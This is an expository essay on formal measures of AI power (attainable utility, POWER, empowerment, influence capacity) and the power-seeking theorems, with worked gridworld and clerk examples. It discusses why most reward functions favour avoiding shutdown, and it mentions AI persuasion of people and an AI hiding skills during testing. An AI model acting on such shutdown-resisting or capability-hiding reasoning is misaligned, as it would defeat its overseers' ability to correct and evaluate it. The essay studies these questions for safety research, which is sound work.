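AUP penalises changes in what the *AI* could achieve. The gridworld robot avoids bumping into the human without any information about what he wants or can do, because contact would remove him from the grid, which changes the states the robot can reach and therefore its own Q-values. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, also point out that AUP measures what an action rules out for the agent, not what humans can do.

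The difference matters most when the AI can undo what it has done. Turner and colleagues proved that if an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, its attainable utility for any reward between 0 and 1 differs by at most 1 between them. That is a tiny change in the gridworlds, where the discount factor of 0.996 allows attainable utility as high as 250.

Suppose a robot locks Beth in her room and could restore everything by unlocking the door. AUP penalizes the robot very little for locking the door. While Beth remains unable to leave, the robot gets no further penalty for keeping it locked, because doing nothing always has a penalty of zero.

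### Averaging over goals

AUP compares an agent's attainable utilities before and after an action, but it doesn't combine them into a measure of power. POWER does. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, started from the view that power is a disposition, the ability to achieve a range of goals. They represented the range by a probability distribution over reward functions and averaged the optimal value:

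POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V* is the optimal value for reward function R. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the present state, because the agent can't change where it already is. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns a discounted total into an average reward per step, so the score doesn't grow without limit as the agent discounts future rewards less.

At the crossroads, the robot can reach any of k rooms for certain and stay there. If the rooms' rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, it does best by going to the room with the highest reward. The chance that all k rewards are below some number x is xᵏ, so the average of the highest is

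1 − 1/(k + 1) = k/(k + 1).

| Outcomes the agent can choose between | Empowerment | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 bit | 0.67 |
| 4 | 2 bits | 0.80 |
| 16 | 4 bits | 0.94 |

Unreliable actions lower the score. The heater dial lands on the better position nine times in ten and on the worse one otherwise, so the score is 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/3 ≈ 0.63.

An agent with only one possible outcome still scores 0.50, because its single room has an average reward of 0.50. This is luck in Barry's sense. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, objects to POWER partly for this reason, arguing that a measure of power should track an agent's ability to change outcomes rather than how good they already are. We could subtract 0.50 from every score in the crossroads example, but the right amount to subtract varies between environments.

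Turner and colleagues think POWER suits these models better than empowerment does, partly because measuring empowerment requires choosing a horizon arbitrarily. In one of their examples, an agent's empowerment depends on whether the horizon is an odd or even number of steps, no matter how long the horizon is.

POWER can also weigh options by importance, but only if the analyst supplies the weights. With independent uniform rewards, the decorator with 16 colours scores 0.94 and the doctor with the antidote 0.67, so POWER ranks them as empowerment did. If the rewards for colours range only from 0 to 0.01, the decorator's score falls below 0.01. The lighthouse keeper and the prison governor both score 0.94 if each of their 16 arrangements has an independent uniform reward. POWER as defined here models a single agent, so the prisoners are part of the state.

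### Why shutdown is rarely the best ending

The power-seeking theorems describe what is optimal for *most* reward functions. Suppose a robot can go left and be switched off permanently, or go right and choose one of three other places to stay forever. There are 24 ways to assign rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four endings. Being switched off has the highest reward in 6 of them, so going right is optimal in the other 18, even though nobody has assumed that the robot values survival.

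Turner and colleagues generalised this argument by taking any reward function, or any distribution over reward functions, and considering every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. If the futures available after one action include a relabelled copy of those available after another, then, under some further conditions, the first action is more likely to be optimal under at least as many reassignments as the second is. The first action also tends to lead to at least as much POWER.

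A version for agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future requires less symmetry. Only the states or cycles in which the agent could remain matter, and an agent that is switched off can usually remain in only one. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a player who hits a ghost can reach only the "game over" screen, while one who stays alive can reach thousands of other endings. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though few resemble the game's real score.

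But an action that leads to more POWER isn't always more likely to be optimal. In another of the paper's examples, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, but the second action is optimal with probability 2/3. The same numbers would arise if a long road led to three towns and a short road led to only two of them. Two travellers in three would prefer one of those two towns and take the short road, although the long road would keep more options open.

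The theorems are about power-to. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents that care enough about the distant future would tend to gather resources at others' expense, though they say they don't yet formally understand when or why seeking POWER would disempower other agents. Their proofs assume optimal behaviour in finite, fully observable environments, and irregular randomness can prevent the theorems from applying.

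### What the critics dispute

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) that the theorems don't establish much about AI risk and that the leading ones face five challenges. Other critics have asked whether such results are trivial, whether they predict what agents will do, and whether they depend too much on how we choose the reward functions.

The charge of triviality has some basis. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow points out that if we define power as the ability to pursue our ends without giving anything up, power is useful by definition. *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, an earlier post on the theory, describes one of its own links between power and instrumental convergence as "a bit tautological". The two-roads example is a good reply for the later theory, because it shows an exception and a tautology couldn't have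 one.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) distinguishes the claim that power would help agents achieve their goals from the claim that agents will pursue power. Agents have several goals and often won't sacrifice all the rest for one. To predict catastrophe, we would need to show that an AI would be willing to disempower humanity completely to gain power.

In the theorems, a reward function covers everything the agent cares about, including any trade-offs among several goals. An agent that cared about people would have low rewards for states in which people were powerless. Many reassignments of those rewards among states would make seeking power optimal, but we can infer little from this about how often training produces agents that care about people.

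This problem arises because POWER always depends on the distribution of rewards. If the only goal an agent could have were to be switched off, the off state would have the most POWER. Turner and colleagues avoid choosing one distribution by counting all the reassignments, but a simple count treats them all as equally likely. Only 6 of the 24 assignments make switching off optimal, and a designer who rewards a robot for switching itself off is deliberately choosing one of those 6. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but reply that this may be hard to do.

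In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) partly defends the idea with weaker assumptions. He replaces rewards collected over time with a utility for each final outcome. He draws these utilities at random, favouring no outcome over another and allowing every pattern of preferences except indifference to everything. The agent chooses between *lotteries*, each of which gives a probability of reaching each outcome.

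Tarsney proves that if one choice makes available all the lotteries that another does and more, a random agent is more likely to take it. If the choice expands the set of lotteries in every direction, the agent is practically certain to take it. Under some idealisation, survival usually expands the set, because an agent that survives could do nothing and get the same results as if it had died. Free information never shrinks the set, because the agent can ignore it.

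The result is weaker when we compare options after relabelling. In one of Tarsney's examples, going up gives chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 of outcomes A, B and C. Going down lets the agent choose between two lotteries:

- 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6
- 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6

If A and B swapped labels, the lottery from going up would match the first lottery available from going down. Up to relabelling, then, going down offers everything going up does and more. But the agent is equally likely to go up or down, because it goes up whenever it prefers A to B.

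Tarsney also accepts that real choices nearly always close off some possibilities while opening others. He concludes that power-seeking is a real tendency but often a poor guide to what an agent will do, because we can't always rank its options by power without knowing its goals. He thinks the tendency is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. This seems fair. The theorems give a reason to expect many kinds of agent to resist shutdown, but the strength of that reason depends on what training makes likely.

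### Comparing futures without choosing a distribution

Some states can be compared without averaging over goals. State A *dominates* state B if the agent could bring about from A every future it could bring about from B. Oberman describes a future by how much of its discounted time the agent spends in each state and which actions it takes there. Under this description, A dominates B exactly when the agent can do at least as well from A as from B, whatever its goal.

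A castaway with a boat seems to dominate one without, because she could burn the boat. Strictly, the comparison should leave out the present moment, as POWER does. Otherwise the castaway without a boat has a future that the other lacks, one in which she has no boat right now. Tarsney's version avoids this by comparing only final outcomes.

Oberman treats POWER and empowerment as two ways of turning a set of futures into a number. Measures that never fall when the set grows will agree with the dominance order wherever it ranks two states, so they can disagree with each other only about pairs that the order leaves unranked.

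Pairs of situations that the dominance order doesn't rank are common. Oberman's example is a rich person who can't leave the house and a poor one who can go anywhere. The order also doesn't rank the prison governor's situations before and after she loses control of two cells and gains control of three lamps, because she gains some futures and loses others. Her empowerment rises from 4 bits to 5, and her POWER, with independent uniform rewards, rises from 0.94 to 0.97.

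Leaving the two situations unranked is more cautious than giving one a higher score, but it is no more informative about power over people. The order also wouldn't rank a lighthouse keeper's situations before and after exchanging two lamps for three different ones.

### Optimal play and the winning lottery ticket

Attainable utility and POWER both count unused power, because they measure how well an agent would do if it had a given goal. They score outcomes rather than resources, so money in an account raises the score only if the agent could use it to do better at some goal. Both start from the agent's present state, so like empowerment they are closer to ableness than to ability.

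POWER can exaggerate ableness, however, because it assumes optimal play. Turner and colleagues give the example of a lottery. Some policy picks the winning ticket, but it would be wrong to say that a buyer has the power to win with high probability. Similarly, a thief could open a locked safe by entering the right digits, and POWER is calculated as if she would do so whenever a goal requires it. But she lacks the ableness to open the safe if she doesn't know the combination.

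The paper's proposed remedy is to replace the optimal policy for each goal with the best one the agent knows. In its example, an agent could finish in any of five end states, but reaching two of them requires finding a single correct action among an astronomically large number. If the rewards are uniform, the scores are as follows:

| What the agent knows | Score with the best policy it knows | Ordinary POWER |
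|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it acts at random | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| How to reach the three easy end states | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| How to reach all five | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Unlike effective empowerment, this correction doesn't bring back the exercise fallacy, because it still covers goals the agent doesn't have. But someone has to find out what the agent would do if it had each goal. If an AI hid a skill during testing, its score would be too low.

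AUP can also miss abilities in practice because its programs use learned Q-values instead of optimal ones. If an action gives the agent an ability that the learned values don't reflect, the penalty won't count it.

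## What is lost when other people are treated as part of the environment

Empowerment, attainable utility and POWER all start from a transition kernel for a single agent. Most AI systems work among people whose actions also affect what happens next, so scoring such a system with these measures requires turning a Markov game into an MDP. The conversion loses information about which of the AI's effects depend on people, and it treats those people's behaviour as fixed, although they may change it in response to the AI.

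### Averaging over what other people do

To get a kernel for the AI alone, the analyst fixes everybody else's policy and averages over their actions, as in the earlier example of the latch. Suppose there is one other person, B, whose policy π gives the probability of each action b in state s. If P is the kernel of the game, the AI's own kernel is

K(s′ | s, a) = Σ π(b | s) × P(s′ | s, a, b), summed over B's actions b.

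Each term is the chance that B does b, multiplied by the chance that s′ follows when the AI does a and B does b. The sum covers everything B might do, so B's action appears only on the right-hand side.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) states that this reduction is exact if the other people's policies stay the same. The AI's optimal policy in the resulting MDP is then its best response to those policies in the original game. With several other people, the formula multiplies the probabilities of their actions, which assumes that they choose independently of one another in each state.

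Treating other people as part of the environment is a common way to simplify a problem. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes this as treating the other agents as one more source of noise. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) scores each agent by the capacity of the channel from its actions to its future state, with every other agent's actions counted as noise. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do the same from the human's side, averaging over the robot's actions before calculating the person's empowerment.

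In a Markov game the players act at the same time, so B can't respond to something the AI does in the same step. If B follows instructions, the analyst can split the step in two, so that the AI's instruction becomes part of the state before B acts on it.

### A machine and a clerk

Suppose an AI controls the heater dial in one of two rooms. In the machine room, it turns the dial through a machine that slips one time in ten. In the clerk's room, it can't move the dial itself, so it tells a clerk where to set it, and the dial always goes where she puts it. She obeys 80 per cent of the time. Otherwise she ignores the instruction and picks one of the two positions at random, which gives the AI the position it wanted half the time anyway. The dial therefore ends up in the right position with probability

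0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

The dial ends up in the wrong position one time in ten, just as in the machine room. Averaging over the clerk's actions therefore gives the AI the same kernel in both rooms, and any calculation that starts from that kernel gives the same answer for both. As with the slipping dial, the AI has about 0.53 bits of empowerment, a POWER of 0.63, and an attainable utility of 9 for warmth and 9 for cold.

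The attainable-utility penalty is also the same in both rooms. Suppose the designers treat "off" as doing nothing and use warmth and cold as the auxiliary goals. For warmth, the Q-value is 9 for "on" and 8.2 for "off". For cold, it is 8.2 for "on" and 9 for "off". The absolute differences add up to 1.6, and dividing by 17.2, the sum of the Q-values for "off", gives a scaled penalty of about 0.09.

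But the AI has power over someone only in the clerk's room. The clerk sets the dial to "on" with probability 0.9 if the AI tells her "on" and 0.1 if it tells her "off". Subtracting the second probability from the first, as Dahl does, gives 0.8. The result is the same for the machine. Dahl's definition excludes machines, but the kernel doesn't record whether a person is moving the dial.

Other arrangements lead to the same kernel as well:

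| What moves the dial | The AI's power over where the clerk sets it | The AI's empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| A machine that slips one time in ten, while a clerk watches | 0 | 0.53 bits |
| A clerk who obeys 80 per cent of the time | 0.8 | 0.53 bits |
| A clerk who always obeys, with a dial that slips one time in ten | 1 | 0.53 bits |

An agent with an empowerment of 0.53 bits could therefore have no power over the clerk, complete control over her choice, or one of many degrees of control in between.

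### Why no measure of the kernel can separate the rooms

The example supports a general result. Let m be any measure whose value depends only on the AI's kernel once the analyst has chosen settings such as the horizon, discount factor and goals.

1. The two rooms have the same kernel, so m has the same value in both.
2. The AI has power over someone in only one of them, so the value of m can't show whether it has power over anyone.

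The proof is trivial once we know that the measures depend only on the kernel and the settings, which they do. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* notes that empowerment's search for the best mixture of actions leaves the channel fixed. Turner and colleagues define POWER using only the states, actions, transition probabilities, discount factor and distribution of rewards. The attainable-utility penalty requires the designers to choose auxiliary goals and a do-nothing action, but they can make the same choices in both rooms. Effective empowerment also depends on the AI's policy, so its value is the same in both rooms if the AI behaves the same way in each.

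Power-over differs in structure from power-to. *Automatic Authorities* (2024) describes it as a relation between two parties, in which A has power over B. A single-agent kernel specifies what follows from A's actions but doesn't represent B separately from the environment.

Some definitions of power-over require still more information about B. *A mathematical theory of power* (2024) quotes the economist Pranab Bardhan's suggestion that A has power over B if A can alter the game in a way that changes B's equilibrium outcome. In an equilibrium, no player would gain by being the only one to switch strategies. The paper also quotes Michael Taylor, whose definition, like Dowding's definition of social power, concerns changing other people's incentives.

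To apply either definition to the clerk, we would need to know what she wants and what would happen to her if she refused. One clerk might obey 80 per cent of the time because she fears losing her job, and another might obey just as often because she trusts the AI's judgement. The kernel would be the same for both, although the first seems much more like a victim of power.

### Counted but not identified

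The best defense of these measures is that they already include power over the clerk. If she goes home and nobody replaces her, the AI's empowerment falls from 0.53 bits to zero, as we should expect if power over people is a kind of power to bring about outcomes. Someone who only wants to know how much the AI could do, by whatever means, has no reason to distinguish the clerk from the machine.

This reply shows that the total includes power over the clerk, but not that the total distinguishes this from other kinds of power. The AI's empowerment would fall by the same amount if somebody removed the machine from the machine room.

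Removing each person from the model in turn and seeing how far the AI's empowerment score fell would measure how much the AI depends on each person, not how much power it has over them. If an engineer at the local power station stopped work and the AI shut down, its empowerment would fall to zero, even if it had never had any influence over the engineer. The test would also require a list of the people involved, which the kernel doesn't contain.

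The total can also move in the opposite direction from power over people. Suppose the AI's owners replace the slipping machine with a clerk who obeys 70 per cent of the time and otherwise chooses at random. The dial now ends up wrong 15 per cent of the time, so the AI's empowerment falls from 0.53 to 0.39 bits, but the AI has gained power over a person, with a Dahl score of 0.7. If the owners then replace the clerk with a machine that never slips, empowerment rises to 1 bit and the AI loses its power over her. Someone who watched only for increases in empowerment would notice the switch to the reliable machine but miss the switch that gave the AI power over the clerk.

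This makes it risky to infer anything about people's position from an AI's POWER. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* objects that more POWER only puts an agent in a better position to achieve its goals, which might be to benefit humanity or save the whales. It also reports Gallow's argument that disempowering people could reduce an AI's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with. In the clerk's room, for example, the AI can do less if she leaves and there is no machine to replace her.

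### Recording the clerk's action in the state

A defender could also say that the example describes the rooms too coarsely. The analyst could include the clerk's action in the state, so that each state records both where the dial is and where she tried to set it.

This raises the AI's empowerment from 0.53 bits to 1 bit when the clerk always obeys but the dial slips, because her action reveals the AI's instruction exactly. The analyst can also leave out the dial and calculate the capacity of the channel from the AI's instructions to the clerk's action. Unlike the original score, that capacity distinguishes the three clerks. It is 1 bit for the clerk who always obeys, 0.53 bits for the one who obeys 80 per cent of the time and zero for the one who only watches.

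But a machine could have a lever that always moves as instructed, connected to a dial that slips. If the state records the lever's position, the AI has 1 bit of empowerment here too. The two kernels then differ only in the names of their states, with "lever on" in one and "clerk chose on" in the other. Renaming states doesn't affect empowerment, and it doesn't affect POWER when the rewards are independent and uniform.

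Recording the clerk's action therefore gives the analyst the information needed to measure power over the clerk, but the original formulas don't use it for that. To measure that power, the analyst has to decide which part of the state describes a person's action and then calculate the AI's influence on that part. This is a new measure that represents the other person explicitly.

The result also depends on which facts about the person the state records. If it recorded only Beth's movements, it would miss a locked door on an evening when she stayed in anyway. The analyst could add the position of the lock, but control over the lock would then add to empowerment in the same way as control over a lamp.

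### When the clerk stops obeying

Holding other people's behaviour fixed causes a separate problem, even for someone who cares only about the AI's total power. People learn, resist, bargain and coordinate, so what they do now can be a poor guide to what they would do if the AI acted differently.

A kernel is *stationary* if its probabilities don't change over time. As *Reinforcement Learning* explains, each agent's kernel depends on the other agents' policies, so it can be non-stationary even when the environment is stationary. In the clerk's room, the dial always goes where the clerk puts it. If she starts obeying the AI less often, the AI's kernel changes even though the dial works as before.

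Garrido-Merchán points out that the single-agent reduction fails whenever several agents are learning at once. Each agent seeks the best response to policies the others are still changing, so the usual guarantee that its estimates will converge doesn't hold. He attributes this failure to the modelling assumption, so better programming wouldn't fix it.

Suppose a heatwave begins after the third step and makes it harmful to turn the heater on. From then on, the clerk keeps the dial on "off" whatever the AI tells her.

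| The AI's score at the start, unless stated | If the clerk went on obeying as before | If she refuses during the heatwave |
|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility for warmth | 9 | 2.4 |
| Attainable utility for cold | 9 | 9.7 |
| One-step empowerment before the heatwave | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits |
| One-step empowerment during the heatwave | 0.53 bits | 0 bits |

The figure of 2.4 comes from the first three steps, which contribute 0.9 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81). After that, an AI rewarded for warmth gets nothing. An AI rewarded for cold does slightly better than before, because the clerk no longer turns the heater on by mistake.

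An analyst who assumes the clerk will keep obeying will overstate what the AI can achieve, but only for the goal she resists. This is a particular problem for POWER, which covers many possible goals but is calculated as if other people follow the same rule whatever the AI's goal. If the evidence about the clerk comes from an AI with harmless goals, the analyst might treat her as just as willing to help it burn the building down, which would make the scores least reliable for the goals people would most want to stop.

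### Reactions that a fixed policy can include

A fixed policy can produce changing behaviour. The clerk may always have followed the same rule, obeying 80 per cent of the time in ordinary weather and refusing in a heatwave. If the state records the weather and how long until it changes, that rule is a fixed policy, and the resulting kernel gives the correct scores. The mistake was to estimate her rule from cool days and apply it to hot ones.

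Garrido-Merchán shows that the reduction still works when people's policies depend on memory, provided the memory has a finite number of states and the model's state includes it. For example, if the clerk never obeys again after one harmful instruction, the state has to include whether she still trusts the AI. AUP would then penalise an instruction that destroyed her trust, because the AI could achieve less afterwards. If the AI can't tell whether she trusts it, the model becomes a *partially observable* MDP, in which the agent doesn't know the whole state.

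Heitzig and Potham model human behaviour in a similar way. People can respond to what the robot has already done, because its past actions affect the present state. But their policy doesn't depend on the robot's policy, and the model doesn't assume that they play a best response to that policy, since they can't observe it.

That seems reasonable if the clerk knows only what the AI has done so far. But suppose she hears that its owners have given it a new goal she thinks is dangerous. She might refuse its next instruction even though the AI hasn't yet done anything different. To calculate what the AI could achieve with that goal, the analyst would need to know how she would respond to the goal as well as to the AI's past actions.

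### Bargaining and acting together

The clerk might also realise that the AI can't set the dial without her. If the reward is money and she demands half of it to keep obeying, the AI's attainable utility for warmth falls from 9 to 4.5. The records from before her demand would contain no sign of this.

Coordination among people can lower an AI's chance of success even if none of them becomes less obedient. Suppose an AI needs at least one of three clerks to carry out a harmful order, and each clerk refuses such orders 20 per cent of the time. If they decide independently, all three refuse with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, so the AI succeeds 99.2 per cent of the time. If they always decide together, all three refuse 20 per cent of the time, so the AI succeeds only 80 per cent of the time. Each clerk's refusal rate is the same in both cases, so an analyst who knew only those rates and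 multiplied them together would overstate the AI's chances when the clerks decide together.

Holding other people's behaviour fixed can also understate what an AI could achieve. Garrido-Merchán describes a game in which two agents each choose one of three actions and both receive the reward shown:

| First agent's action | Partner chooses A | Partner chooses B | Partner chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
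| A | 10 | −20 | 0 |
| B | −20 | 6 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 4 |

If the partner is still choosing at random, A is worth −3.3 on average, B is worth −4.7 and C is worth 1.3. The first agent's best choice is therefore C, with an attainable reward of only 1.3. But if the two agents could agree to choose A, each would get 10. When both learn separately from estimates like these, they settle on C and get 4.

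An AI might also be able to change the clerk's policy. If it could persuade her to obey every time, its empowerment would rise from 0.53 bits to 1 bit. The analyst could include this by making persuasion one of the AI's actions and the clerk's willingness to obey part of the state. A kernel that assumes a fixed 80 per cent chance that she obeys excludes persuasion, even though changing what people are willing to do is one of the main ways to gain power over them.

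Replacing the fixed policy with the worst possible one doesn't solve the problem either. Oberman defines a person's power by what she can guarantee whatever an AI adviser tells her, which avoids having to predict the adviser's messages. By that standard, the AI in the clerk's room would have a guaranteed value of zero for warmth, because the clerk could always leave the heater off. That figure is useful for judging whether the clerk could stop the AI, but it greatly underestimates what the AI can get from a clerk who usually obeys.

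The faster people can respond, the more error comes from treating their behaviour as fixed. If an AI makes thousands of trades a minute and its managers review the results once a week, treating their behaviour as fixed for an hour probably causes little error. Over a year, however, they could restrict what it trades, hire a competitor or switch it off.

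## Measures that represent the other person explicitly

To measure an AI's power over the clerk rather than just the dial, an analyst has to specify which part of the model represents the clerk. Researchers have done this in several ways. Some measure what another agent does in response to the AI, and others measure what that agent can do while the AI is present. Ada's lock could change what Beth was able to do without changing what she did, and a film recommendation could do the reverse, so an AI might score high on one measure and zero on another.

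### From the AI's action to the clerk's action

Empowerment becomes a measure of influence over a person if we replace the next state with the person's next action:

C(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; B), given the present state s.

Here A is the AI's action, B is the person's next action, and the maximum is taken over every way of choosing among the AI's actions. As with empowerment, the probabilities must describe what the AI's actions cause, not just what they predict.

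The capacity is about 0.53 bits in the clerk's room, where the clerk sets the dial as told nine times out of ten, and zero in the machine room, where a clerk only watches.

If the clerk is equally likely to follow either instruction, Dahl's M fixes the capacity:

| Dahl's M | Capacity from the AI's action to the clerk's |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 bits |
| 0.1 | 0.007 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.19 bits |
| 0.8 | 0.53 bits |
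| 1 | 1 bit |
| −0.8 | 0.53 bits |

Capacity in bits is close to zero when influence is weak. An AI that could move every voter's chance of supporting a candidate from 45 to 55 per cent could decide most close elections, but its capacity over each voter would be only 0.007 bits. The last row describes Dahl's contrary son, who goes swimming when his father asks him to mow the lawn. Capacity counts the father's influence in full, which seems right if the father has noticed the pattern and wrong if he hasn't.

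The capacity from the AI's action to the clerk's action can also show whether the AI has ways to influence the dial without going through her. If the AI can affect the dial only through the clerk, its influence over the dial can't exceed its influence over her, because any slipping between her hand and the dial only loses information. So if the AI's empowerment over the dial's next position is greater than its capacity over the clerk's action, some of its influence must bypass her.

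Because this measure takes a maximum, it counts unused power. An AI with an obedient clerk has the same capacity even if it never gives her an order, or gives her the same one every day. But the measure, like empowerment, doesn't account for what matters. If the AI can make the clerk glance left or right by flashing a light, it has 1 bit of capacity over her glances, as much as it would have over a doctor who gave or withheld an antidote on its instructions. The analyst has to decide which of a person's actions to count.

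Abizadeh's mafia godfather is a harder case. He needn't do anything, because his henchmen work out what he wants. Similarly, a clerk who learns that the AI's goal is now warmth might turn the heater on without waiting for instructions, and ignore any that come later. The AI's instructions would then make no difference to what she does, so the capacity would be zero, even though the AI's goal determined where she set the dial. To include this kind of power, the analyst could calculate the capacity from the AI's *goal* to the clerk's action, but would then need to know how she would respond to goals the AI has never had.

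### Rewarding agents for influence

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a closely related quantity for a different purpose. To train groups of artificial agents to coordinate, they gave some agents extra reward for influencing what the others did.

At each step, the program takes the action that the influencer chose and works out how likely the other agent is to respond in each possible way. It then imagines the influencer taking other actions, works out the responses to those, and averages them, weighting each action by how often the influencer would take it. The reward is the difference between the response to the actual action and this average:

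reward = D[p(b | a, s) ‖ p(b | s)],

where a is the influencer's action, b is the other agent's, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. With several other agents, the program adds up the differences.

On average, this reward equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions. Jaques and colleagues describe it as a social form of empowerment, but it leaves out the maximum, so it corresponds to effective empowerment. The clerk who sets the dial as told nine times in ten shows how much this matters:

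| How often the AI says "on" | Average influence reward | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 90% | 0.21 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 99% | 0.02 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Always | 0 bits | 0.53 bits |

The clerk is equally obedient in every row, but the reward falls because the AI's instructions vary less, and an instruction that the AI never gives has no weight in the average. Anyone who used the influence reward to measure power would therefore commit the exercise fallacy. For example, a dictator who always issued the same decree would score zero. This isn't a flaw in the paper, since a training signal has to reward what agents do.

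Jaques and colleagues tested the influence reward in two games for five agents. In *Cleanup*, somebody has to clean a river before apples will grow, but nobody can pick apples while cleaning. In *Harvest*, apples grow back more slowly if the agents pick too many. In both games, groups with the reward eventually collected more than groups without it, even when the agents without it could see one another's actions.

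One influencer in *Cleanup* learned to move only when it was going after an apple, so a neighbour could infer from its movements that there were apples outside the neighbour's view. When the researchers gave agents a separate channel for messages, the agents that responded most to messages also tended to earn more (correlations of 0.67 in *Cleanup* and 0.34 in *Harvest*). Listeners were free to ignore the messages, so agents had to send useful ones to influence them. The researchers warn that this might not hold if agents met only once, because a liar would lose nothing by being found out.

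Another of their tests resembles Beth's room. One agent starts inside a closed box, and the other can either let it out or keep eating apples. An agent trained with the influence reward opened the box in 88 per cent of runs, while one trained without it never did. Opening the box earned a large influence reward because it greatly changed what the trapped agent did next. But the reward depends on the size of the change, not on whether it helps, so if the other agent had begun outside, on its way to the apples, shutting it in could also have earned a large reward. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that agents may be able to influence others in uncooperative ways.

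### Power over a machine, and over a player's position

A person can also influence a machine. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) proposes using empowerment to give robots general guidelines with aims similar to those of Asimov's fictional laws. Under these guidelines, a robot should keep itself working, protect its human partner and respond to what the partner does. It can do this without understanding human language or conventions, which was a practical advantage at the time.

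The robot maintains its own empowerment to keep itself working, and the person's empowerment to protect the person. A third measure, *transfer empowerment*, covers responsiveness and runs from the person's actions to the robot. If the robot's response is its next action, this is the capacity from the AI to the clerk with the roles reversed, so it measures a person's power over a machine. A robot that obeys "stop" and "go" nine times in ten gives the person about 0.53 bits. The figure falls to zero if the person walks out of earshot, so a robot that tries to keep it high has a reason to stay nearby.

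Capacity can be quite different in the two directions. Suppose the clerk sets the dial as the AI tells her nine times in ten, and has a switch that always pauses the AI. The AI has 0.53 bits of capacity over her setting of the dial, and she has 1 bit over whether it runs. Subtracting one from the other, as Hobbes's idea of power as an excess suggests, wouldn't be very informative. The result is 0.47 bits in her favour, but being able to pause the AI doesn't help a clerk who doesn't realise that its instructions are bad.

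Transfer empowerment can also measure a machine's influence over a person. Jaques and colleagues describe a video-game opponent that Christian Guckelsberger and others designed to increase its own empowerment, reduce the player's, and increase its influence over the player's next state. The last goal mostly made the opponent stay close to the player.

Using the player's *state* as the output changes what the measure covers. In a Markov game, an action is what somebody tries to do, and the state records what happens. If Beth doesn't know that an AI has locked her door, she tries the handle just as she would have if it were open. Her action is the same either way, so the AI's capacity over her action is zero, even on an evening when she has theatre tickets. Its capacity over where she ends up isn't:

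| Beth's evening | Chance that she tries to go out | The AI's capacity over where she ends up |
|---|---|---|
| She has flu | 0% | 0 bits |
| She has no plans | 30% | 0.18 bits |
| She has theatre tickets | 90% | 0.76 bits |

Like Dahl's M, these figures depend on Beth's wishes as well as on the lock. The same is true of any measure of the AI's effect on what happens to her that treats her behaviour as fixed. To measure the lock alone, we have to start with Beth's own power and measure how far the AI can change it.

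### POWER when there are several players

Researchers have several ways to score another person's power in a shared world. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) count the goals a person could attain given how others behave. Other researchers have extended POWER or empowerment.

The extension of POWER comes from midco and TurnTrout (2021), in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI alignment. The names are those of Jacob Stavrianos and Alex Turner, the first author of the original work on POWER. They illustrate the idea with a team project. How well you can do depends on your teammates, who might carry out your every wish, sabotage you, or pursue aims of their own. So they hold everyone else's strategy fixed, find the best you could do for each goal you might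 have, and average over the goals:

POWER of player i = average over i's possible goals of [max over i's actions of i's expected reward, given the others' strategies].

Their main result concerns *constant-sum* games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total, so that one player's gain is another's loss. Suppose one player hides a coin on the left or right and another looks in one place. Whoever wins gets 1 and the loser gets 0, so the rewards always add up to 1:

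| How they play | Hider's POWER | Seeker's POWER | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| The hider chooses left nine times in ten, and the seeker looks at random | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| The hider always chooses left, and the seeker always looks right | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In the second row, the seeker could win nine times out of ten by always looking left. The seeker has more POWER because the hider is predictable, even though the seeker isn't using it.

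Stavrianos and Turner prove that the players' total POWER is never less than the constant sum of their rewards, and equals it only in a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing strategy alone. Each player's best response does at least as well as their current strategy, and the rewards from the current strategies always add up to the constant. The total can exceed the constant only if some player has a better response available. So as players improve, they remove one another's opportunities and POWER becomes scarcer.

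In the comments, Daniel Kokotajlo found it odd that total POWER is greater when everyone plays worse, and suggested using each player's share of the total. Turner replied that the result shows our intuitions are wrong. The result seems less odd if we don't treat the total as something the players could have jointly. In the third row, either player could win by playing well, but they can't both win.

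The post suggests that POWER is scarce more generally, so that one player's gain tends to come at another's expense, but it proves this only for constant-sum games. POWER can't be scarce in every game, since two people who want the same thing can both benefit when one of them gets better at achieving it.

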